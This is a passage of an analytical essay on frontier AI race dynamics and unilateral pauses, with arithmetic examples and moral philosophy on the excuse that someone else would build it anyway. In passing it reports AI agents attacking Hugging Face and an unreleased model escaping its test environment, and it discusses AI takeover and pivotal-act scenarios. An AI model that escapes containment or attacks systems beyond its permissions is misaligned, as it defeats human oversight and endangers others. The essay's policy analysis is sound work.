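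The reply is strong if matching the rival adds no risk, because any influence then makes matching worthwhile. In the two-developer example with independent risks, the influence would have to reduce total risk by more than 2.85 points to make matching worthwhile. The strength of the reply also depends on how much influence a company loses by falling behind. Amodei believes that a careful company can pull others towards safer practices even when it is not the leader, though less powerfully.

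### The ratchet

A developer can also add a lot of risk in small steps. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, and developers treat any increase of less than 1 percentage point as small. A new model adds 0.5 points, so its developer releases it. The risk is now 1.5 percent, and that becomes the baseline for the next release. After ten such releases the risk is 6 percent, even though each model's increase counted as small.

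If developers instead compared each model with the original 1 percent and allowed a total rise of at most 1 point, only the first two releases would pass.

The ratchet works equally well when developers take turns. If five companies make two of the ten releases each, no company adds more than 1 point in total, and each can truthfully say that every one of its releases adds little risk. Limiting the risk each release adds does not limit the number of releases, and developers now make them in quick succession. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). However, not every new model makes a catastrophe more likely.

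The baseline can fall again if developers withdraw a model or improve its safeguards. They cannot do either once the model's weights are public, so increases in the baseline from open-weight releases are the hardest to reverse.

### Which baseline to use

A marginal-risk clause compares the developer's model with what rivals have already done, but the risk the developer adds depends on what rivals would do if it held back. If a rival is about to release something just as dangerous anyway, the clause is too strict. But if a rival rushed out an unsafe model because the developer was racing, the developer would be counting the effects of its own racing as background risk and using them to justify taking more risk.

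*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares a model's dangerous capabilities with two baselines. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company treats as high-risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

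The comparison with o3 ties the decision to a fixed level of danger, but the comparison with other open-weight models could let the danger rise with each release, since the next company can use gpt-oss as its baseline and add a little more.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can do less testing if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must generally have completed its own full risk assessment, so a rival's unsafe release is not enough to justify less testing.

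A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. A developer that compared its models with the world of 2024 would count dangers that rivals had created since then as its own, and might give up a great deal while barely reducing the risk. Comparing with what would otherwise happen measures one developer's effect, but keeping total risk from ratcheting up requires a fixed ceiling, which no developer can enforce alone.

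### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was stricter about the company's own conduct. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, although the 2024 footnote later allowed weaker protections if a rival was careless.

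In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its previous policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. According to GovAI, the main justification was the replacement effect, meaning that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to add protections and others did not.

An appendix on competitors in the new policy says that if Anthropic has a lead, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. The policy's July 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, also has an appendix on competitors.

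Anthropic's 2026 promise is to wait only while its waiting can still delay the frontier, which matches the arithmetic of leads quite closely. But the promise has very little effect in a close race, and it leaves Anthropic to judge the size of its own lead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Critics also objected that if the promise to pause had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

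That history makes Anthropic's later promises less credible, including any meant to persuade rivals to slow down. A rival that has seen Anthropic drop one promise because of competition has reason to expect it to drop another when that one becomes hard to keep.

### Amodei's account of Anthropic's effect

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. In the terms used here, the idea is that Anthropic's marginal contribution to that risk could be negative.

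Amodei's main reason is that rivals copy Anthropic's safer practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei also admits that, although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". The net result depends on which effect is stronger, and he does not estimate either. He says only that he thinks the company's record supports its strategy.

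Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws a less favourable conclusion from the same admission. He argues that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. If even the best safety practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the harm from this outweighs the benefit, particularly since a company can set a good example from second place.

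Amodei's views on speed also changed over the autumn. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, and he urged every developer to behave as if the attack had been its own failure.

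The essay proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps, which makes its conduct easier to check but does not directly slow its research.

That step seems to have spread. Amodei points out that the White House accord, which Anthropic's main American rivals signed later in September, recommended something similar for the whole industry. This is the clearest recent example of a favourable response effect, though rivals may find it easier to copy a commitment that barely slows them down.

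### The delay and the 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

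Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier. It limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its tools for detecting misuse. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

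Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as an experiment, meant as a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. According to The Straits Times, METR had found earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

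The 14-day wait is probably more important than the six-week postponement of one training run, which made the headlines. On the earlier estimate from Lifland's modelling, the wait removes about 0.4 points of risk if Anthropic keeps it up, roughly ten times as much as the postponement.

The wait also offers a way to estimate how much of the loss Anthropic counts as its own. If a catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion, removing 0.4 percentage points of risk is worth $4 billion to it. If winning is also worth $1 trillion, a company that counted only its own gains and losses would accept the wait only if waiting lowered its chance of winning by less than 0.4 points. Rivals have recently matched record-setting models within weeks, so falling a month behind could easily lower that chance by more. If it does, Anthropic is either counting some of the harm to other people or expecting another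 reward, such as the trust of customers and regulators.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary wait achieves about a fifth to a quarter as much as the legal requirement would. The gap is equally consistent with a company that would slow down much further if its rivals had to do the same and with one that likes the idea of restraint but doesn't want to make the sacrifices it requires.

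### OpenAI's pause and principles

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Lotz dates a delay of this kind to September.

The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time. In September, the company was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Computing power not used to train a new model can serve customers instead. The pause also did not leave OpenAI behind for long, since its GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best public model in November.

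Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A few days later he publicly supported pacing AI development and acknowledged that it would have downsides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

On November 30, hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under their two principles, the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of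 how well a model predicts text.

Limits of this kind would stop the ratchet if they worked, because each developer would have to meet a fixed standard however dangerous its rivals' models were. But Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a developer broke it. The principles also conflict with OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, because they bar every developer from passing a limit without adequate safeguards, yet the clause means OpenAI can treat a rival's breach as a reason to lower its safeguards.

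Altman and Brockman make one promise that does not depend on rivals. They say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Amodei similarly says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, neither commitment makes an exception for a rival that would go ahead anyway. However, neither company has named a test result that would trigger its commitment.

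By early December, no rival was publicly known to have matched Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently. In theory, a credible commitment can slow rivals, but a few days is too short a time to test that, and a rival that had postponed a training run might not announce it.

### Restraint, self-interest or a cheap signal

Anthropic's conduct fits a commercial explanation. Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit his company, because they would force rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, at a time when Anthropic was winning the race. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his business ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

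Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, after raising a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Some of the work the delay allowed is also plainly good for business. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and better security protects the public and also keeps thieves from taking its models.

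Commercial interest does not fully explain Anthropic's conduct, though. A leader gains when every company has to slow down, because it keeps its lead, but it gains much less from slowing down alone. The delay and the 14-day wait bind only Anthropic. OpenAI has already caught up on public scores, so a delay into January outlasts Anthropic's visible lead. Unless Anthropic has a larger lead with unreleased models, it is doing more than version 3.0 of its policy would require.

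Even before the delay, critics suspected that such gestures meant little. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes the reaction to a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Critics called the letter virtue signalling and asked why the industry needed the government's help to stop work it could stop itself. They had a point about the industry as a whole, but a single company can stop only its own work.

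Outsiders can learn from a signal only if a careless company would not find it worthwhile to send. Suppose a delay costs $3 billion in lost business and a reputation for caution is worth $5 billion. A company that cared nothing about safety would then delay too, so the delay would not show that a company cares about safety. If the delay cost $10 billion, only a company with some motive besides reputation would choose it.

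Investors did not seem to think the delay would cost Anthropic much. The Straits Times reports that the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and investors may have welcomed stronger security. But if investors had considered the delay ruinous, the price would probably have fallen.

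Outsiders also need to know that the delay is real. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could confirm that no large training run has begun. Karpf doubts that they would be independent enough, because they would work at Anthropic's offices and could earn far more by joining its staff. Banks have similar supervisors, but a government imposes them and can punish a bank that misleads them.

Anthropic's record is also inconclusive. Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. A mixture of motives best explains its recent steps. It seems willing to give up something to reduce the risk, but much less than it would ask everyone to give up together. Better evidence should be available in January. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends its delay, the commercial explanation will be much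 harder to defend.

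## Whether a careful developer lowers the risk by stopping alone

Anthropic's present delay is temporary. In the autumn of 2026, researchers and bloggers argued over whether a careful developer should go further and stop completely, even if its rivals make no commitment to do the same. Most would welcome a pause that bound every developer. They disagree about what happens when only one company stops, especially how much worse the company that replaced it at the frontier would be.

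### The case for staying

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company leads and "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". According to *What's Happening Now*, Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to agree in advance on what would start and end a pause, with some way to verify compliance. No other major developer responded immediately.

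The statement combines the claim that a less careful company would take over the lead with the claim that rivals and governments would otherwise carry on much as before. A critic can accept the first and reject the second.

Amodei thinks a dictatorship might also take the place of a developer that stops. In September, he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He held the same view at the end of November, when he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland quotes.

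*Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), makes the longest case for staying. It sorts strategies into two broad groups, using the AI Futures Project's labels more loosely than the project does. Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last decades. Plan C is for a world that fails to get one. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build up as long a lead as they can. When AI is close to superintelligence, they agree to pause among themselves and "burn the lead" by spending it on alignment research, with help from their most advanced models. They then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a careless rival would have released its own.

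Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped. A company that has already left the race has no lead to use and no advanced models to study. He therefore opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, as he describes it, careful companies must stop whatever their rivals do, their employees must quit even if they work on alignment, and careful countries must restrict AI even if others race on. He objects that this would give up the chance of carrying out Plan C for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of Plan A.

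Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone should stop unless there is a very good reason to continue. He grants what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives involve something like Plan C. But he doubts that a pause and Plan C conflict as much as Alexander thinks, because a company that stops and explains why may make other companies more careful, which also helps Plan C. He expects moderate forms of stopping and raising awareness to help both plans, though he is unsure.

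### How much speed a safer leader can afford

To illustrate the replacement argument, suppose a careful leader's AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its replacement's AI would carry 15 percent. Suppose also that only the winner's AI affects the risk. If the careful company is certain to win, its presence lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, not counting the effect of its speed.

A careful developer's speed raises the risk no matter who wins, because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and rivals copy its methods or hurry to keep up. Staying in the race does net harm once this increase exceeds 5 percentage points.

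A company that might lose can afford less, since if it loses, the world gets both the faster race and the riskier winner. The general rule is

break-even increase from speed = chance of winning × (replacement's risk − own risk).

The table converts the break-even increase into time, using the earlier illustration that each year of delay removes 5 points of risk.

| Careful company's chance of winning if it stays | Total risk before counting its speed | Break-even increase from speed | How far it may bring the frontier forward |
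|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10% | 5 points | 12 months |
| 1 in 2 | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 6 months |
| 1 in 3 | 13.3% | 1.7 points | 4 months |
| 1 in 5 | 14% | 1 point | 2.4 months |

The highest estimate of Anthropic's lead in November 2026 is four months. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of winning and was bringing the frontier forward by four months, its presence would make no difference to the total risk. If it was bringing the frontier forward by only a week, its presence would lower the risk by about 1.6 points. If rivals also built on its discoveries, it could be bringing the frontier forward by more than its lead, and then staying would raise the risk.

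The result is just as sensitive to the gap between the two companies' risks. If the careful company's real risk is 13 percent, the gap is 2 percentage points instead of 5, and every figure in the last two columns shrinks by three-fifths. Nobody has come close to measuring either company's risk to within 2 points.

The rule also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. The paper is mainly about powerful nations, but the doubt applies to companies too. Suppose the careful company wins and a rival deploys its own riskier system a few months later. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, compared with 15 percent if the careful company had never taken part. Winning lowers the risk only if the careful company can then prevent the rival's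 system from doing harm.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic intends to do that. In CA23's view, Anthropic will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause and use its lead to work on alignment, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but admits that it is one of very few complete plans. CA23 also accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy.

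### How long a lead there would be to spend

One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), which allows for a slightly longer lead. If a year of safety work removes 5 points of risk, one month removes 0.4 points and four months remove 1.7.

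A one-month lead could therefore produce the 5-point gap in the example only if that month was worth as much as an ordinary year. It might be if the most advanced AIs can greatly speed up alignment research, as Alexander and Kokotajlo both hope, but those AIs would themselves have to be trustworthy.

Mowshowitz objects that building a lead by advancing capabilities also uses up time that everyone could have spent on safety. Suppose a careful company brings dangerous AI forward by four months, partly through methods that its rivals copy, and ends up with a one-month lead. Everyone loses four months of earlier safety work, and one company gains a month of later safety work. Leaving aside any other difference between the companies, the trade is worthwhile only if the one later month is worth more than the four earlier ones.

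Alexander can reply that a short lead is still better than none. If several careful companies pause together, they can also use their joint lead over the next competitor, so his plan does not rely on one company's lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the leading American companies stopped together and Chinese developers kept their pace, the American companies would have up to 6 to 12 months, worth 2.5 to 5 points at the same rate. A joint pause could be worth roughly six to twelve times as much as one company's month. Alexander wants such an agreement too, but he thinks a careful company must stay in the race until it gets one.

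### Pausing to see who follows

A company could also stop first and see whether the others join it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of stopping alone, in which the company gives up. In the version Irving defends, a leading developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to its existing products instead of firing them. If nobody follows, it starts training again.

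A company that pauses alone decides what counts as pausing and can fit the rules to its own teams. This makes the pause much easier to begin than one that several companies must define together. The company can later tighten the definition and make it more compatible with what other companies and countries do.

Whether a careful company lowers the risk by stopping alone depends on how likely the others are to follow. Suppose it has an even chance of winning the race and its speed adds 1 point to the risk. Using the earlier figures of 10 percent if it wins and 15 percent if another company wins, the total risk if it stays in the race is 13.5 percent. If it stops for good, the risk is 15 percent if the others continue and, we assume, 5 percent if they all stop too. Stopping therefore lowers the overall risk if the chance that the others follow is above 15 percent.

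Irving's version adds less risk when it fails. Suppose an unsuccessful pause cuts the company's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. The total risk is then 14 percent, half a percentage point more than if it had never paused. Pausing therefore lowers the expected risk if the chance that the others follow is above about 6 percent.

These thresholds are low because the careful company was doing little good by staying. A company that was certain to win and added no risk through its speed would give up a 5-point reduction, so stopping permanently would require at least a 50 percent chance that the others followed. The better a company's position and the greater its advantage in safety, the harder it is to justify stopping alone.

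Alexander's alternative is to ask companies to promise to pause if their rivals do. This seems easier to ask for than stopping alone, because a company that makes the promise risks nothing if its rivals refuse, but Irving denies that it is always easier. A company can stop its own training runs without judging what its rivals are doing or would do. To keep a conditional promise, it has to act on ambiguous evidence about both, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

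The same difficulty returns when the pause is due to end. A company that has stopped must decide whether anyone has followed, and a rival may have slowed down without saying so. Its investors will also want it to conclude that nobody has followed. If rivals expect the pause to end within a few weeks, they may just wait. A longer pause is a more convincing offer but sets the company back further if they refuse.

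Lifland recommends a similar sequence for the United States as a whole. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The government can bind all American companies at once, so less careful developers among them could not take the lead during the talks.

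### Closing down for good

In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Dickens (2026) argues that one of the leading companies, no matter which, should close and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe. The argument relies on the shock this would cause, since Dickens finds it hard to believe that politicians would ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars giving up everything because it thought its product might end the human race. The closure would also show developers who say they would slow down together that coordination might be possible.

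A shutdown loses more than a temporary pause if nobody follows, so it is the better choice only if it has a larger effect on others. In the example, if Irving's pause had a 10 percent chance of making everyone else stop, the total risk would be 13.1 percent. A permanent shutdown would need a 19 percent chance to reach the same total risk. It might have that chance, because observers know that a company that can restart next month has given up less than one that shuts down for good.

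One objection is that a careful company that shuts down can no longer do safety research. Dickens replies that the research companies do now does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A company that disagreed could stop building new models and spend its entire budget on safety and international coordination until the money ran out. Dickens also doubts that safety researchers need to build frontier models. They can study existing models and make deals with other companies for access to newer ones. Dickens and Alexander disagree completely on this point, because Alexander's plan depends on the careful company having the most advanced models.

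Investors might sue a company that shut down. Dickens believes that Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. Dickens is less sure about OpenAI. In the discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Dickens concedes that the chance of any company shutting down under current conditions is minimal.

That concession does not refute the argument, which is about what a company ought to do. But it makes the proposal less useful as a plan, because the people running these companies have shown no sign of making the choice Dickens describes. Alexander, by contrast, is trying to say what careful people should do in the world that their failures leave them with.

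### When every racer thinks it is the careful one

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to the form of the reasoning. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares Plan C with the openly nationalist view that America should race to build AI and dominate everyone else. The two sound very different, but the reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we" are the good side, and that "we" should therefore build it first. Buterin writes that the two are nearly the same in practice.

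Buterin uses one of Alexander's older ideas to argue against him. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence and rhetoric work equally well for both. Buterin puts racing in the same category as violence, because companies with good and bad intentions can both accelerate, and sincerely believing that it is careful gives a company no advantage. He also asks what happens if, in a typical conflict, the other side has equally good reason to think it is right.

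Suppose three companies are equally likely to win the race, and only the winner's system affects the risk. The careful company's system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the other two carry 15 percent each, so the overall risk is 13.3 percent. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises to 15 percent. If either of the others leaves, it falls to 12.5 percent. But if each company believes it is the careful one, all three stay, and two of them raise the risk while believing they lower it.

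Buterin's objection shows that a company's own confidence is poor evidence that it is the 10 percent company, but not that the 10 percent company is wrong to stay. An outside evaluator that compared all three companies could provide better evidence, which is one reason for Anthropic's competitors to accept the inspection Anthropic has volunteered for.

Alexander replied that he had never opposed bargaining. His first choice is an agreement that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He objects only to the idea that if the bargaining fails, the better side should surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the comparisons Alexander offered:

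- People who dislike both American parties can still vote for the one they consider less bad.
- Ukraine should not surrender to Russia because war is evil.
- A country that favours nuclear disarmament should not give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- Honest people who hate Twitter should not leave it to the dishonest.

Pace answers with different comparisons. In one, a drug cartel in Mexico plans to overthrow the government, and some citizens raise their own militia to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartel should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor that they intend to make safe once everyone has joined.

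The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in what happens when the better side wins. In Alexander's, such as voting for the lesser evil, the better side's win does not carry a 10 percent chance of killing voters in both parties. In Pace's, such as the second social network, the product kills its users even if its founders mean well. AI is closer to Pace's cases than to Alexander's to the extent that the danger comes from the careful company's own system rather than from the rival. In the example, the careful company's own risk is two-thirds as large as its replacement's.

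In Pace's analogy, Mexico also has a government that can stop both militias. If governments can restrain all AI developers, there is little reason to admire one for racing. But Alexander is asking what to do if nobody restrains them.

Nuclear weapons may be the hardest comparison for Alexander's side. A country can prevent war without firing its weapons, as in Tan's nuclear standoff, but a developer can hold back a rival with a powerful AI it never uses only if the AI gives it some way to threaten or protect others.

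### When racing provokes racing

All of these arguments treat the rivals' behavior as fixed at some point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing gives competitors a reason to race too. If one side treats AI as a contest with a decisive prize, the other has to consider what losing would mean, so it also speeds up. They add that this gives safety research less chance to work and raises other dangers, including nuclear instability. They conclude that racing is in no one's interest, because cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

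For the careful company in the example, the increase in risk from speed should include its rivals' reaction. With an even chance of winning, the company breaks even if that increase is 2.5 points. If its own acceleration adds 1 point and its rivals' reaction adds another 2, the total is 3 points and staying does harm, though neither part would be enough alone. In several of the race models in earlier sections, rivals also slow down when one competitor credibly does.

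Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument applies better to a choice between racing and cooperating than to a choice between staying and leaving. A careful developer that left today would not undo the alarm it has already caused. Its withdrawal would end a race between two developers, but when there are several rivals, they would still be racing one another.

The argument also supports a middle course, in which a developer stays at the frontier but does not try to extend its lead. Such a developer provokes less fear than one that tries to pull further ahead, and it keeps some influence. Similar advice holds that a company can set a good example from second place. Under Alexander's plan, by contrast, the careful companies would get as far ahead as possible.

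### "If I don't, someone else will"

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is much older than AI. Jonathan Glover discussed it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would if he didn't. Bernard Williams had described a harder case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching such weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

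George is in the position Anthropic believes it is in. If only consequences matter, he should take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, because it treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh and makes him responsible for what another person would do. Mowshowitz is drawn to a similar view. He does not generally think acts can be wrong whatever their consequences, but he finds it plausible that building something that might kill everyone is an exception.

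A careful company is not quite in George's position, however. George can work slowly and keep his job, but the company has to work enthusiastically to keep the lead that justified taking part.

Glover distinguished two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's fraction of the harm, however small.

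By that reasoning, half a percentage point of extinction risk is not negligible, since it comes to 40 million expected deaths. But a developer could still argue that the harm will happen anyway. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to replace anyone who refuses, one refusal saves no beans. Glover accepted that this excuse can sometimes hold for someone who judges acts by their consequences, but one person's refusal may also influence others.

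### Parfit's moral mathematics

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit listed five mistakes people make when adding up the effects of their actions. One is to count your share of a joint result as the effect of your own action. Suppose you and three other people can raise a lift by standing on a platform, which will save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue would be 25 lives, but you should go and save the ten, because the 100 will be saved without you.

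This supports judging a developer by its marginal contribution, as those who defend staying in the race do. A developer can't assume, just because it is one of four companies, that it is responsible for a quarter of the industry's risk or a quarter of its safety research.

Parfit also thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act separately. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither gunman makes a difference to whether the victim dies. But it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

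The leading developers may be such a group, because removing any one of them might barely delay frontier AI progress, while removing them all could delay it by years.

Frank Jackson objected in *Which Effects?* (1997) that what the two gunmen do together can be wrong even if neither individual act is wrong. Parfit's principle identifies a fault but may not show a developer how to correct it. If the other gunman is certain to fire, holding fire saves no one. Someone who accepts the principle might still think that a company should not take part, or that its first duty is to get the others to stop.

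### Acts that might tip the balance

Many harms have thresholds, so most people's acts have no effect and a few have a large one. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), imagines a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Only one customer in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more, and the rest have no effect on the number of chickens killed. A customer who does not know where the count stands has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected harm is one death per chicken bought, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

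The effect of a month's delay in the earlier example of a missing safety fix is the same kind of average. Parfit listed ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in moral reasoning, at least when a great many lives depend on those chances.

Critics have disputed the averaging. Mark Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), points out that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes in demand. A customer may have good reason to think that one purchase is nowhere near a threshold, and its expected effect is then far less than one chicken. Julia Nefsky, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), denies that there must always be a single act that crosses a threshold, since some harms worsen too gradually for any one step to matter.

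Nefsky's objection has less force against racing, because an extinction either happens or does not. Budolfson's objection has more force, because a company that can see a reckless rival a week behind it has specific evidence that its restraint would make no difference, much as one customer's decision not to buy makes no difference when there is spare stock. The company therefore cannot assume that its effect equals the average.

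### Five companies instead of millions

The philosophers' examples often involve crowds, whereas four or five companies lead the race to build AI. This changes the argument in both directions.

A developer can get a fair idea of what its rivals would do if it stopped by looking at their models, hiring and data centres. It therefore doesn't have to rely on an average effect, as a customer among millions does when they can't know whether a particular purchase will make a difference. Sometimes the developer will rightly conclude that its exit would change little.

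Unlike a customer's abstention, a frontier developer's decision to stop is front-page news, so it can influence other developers. Suppose the danger goes away only if all five developers stop. If each of the other four has an independent 50 percent chance of stopping, the fifth developer's decision matters one time in 16. If seeing the fifth stop raises each of those chances to 70 percent, the other four all stop 24 percent of the time. With a million others, even a 99.99 percent chance for each would leave almost no chance that all of them stopped.

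With so few developers, the excuse that they could not act together is also weaker. The heads of five companies can meet and reach an agreement, which a million shoppers cannot do, and Parfit's smallest group is then one whose members all know one another. A company that says its own restraint is useless should explain what it has done to secure everyone else's. By that standard, a public offer to stop if named rivals stop, with terms that outsiders can check, would count for more than either side's analogies.

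The group may not stay small. If the five American leaders stopped, Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind them could eventually take the lead, and cheaper computing power would let others catch up later. So a pause among the five would probably delay the race by months instead of ending it. That is still a far longer delay than one company could achieve alone, and governments could use it to bring the sixth and seventh developers into the pause.
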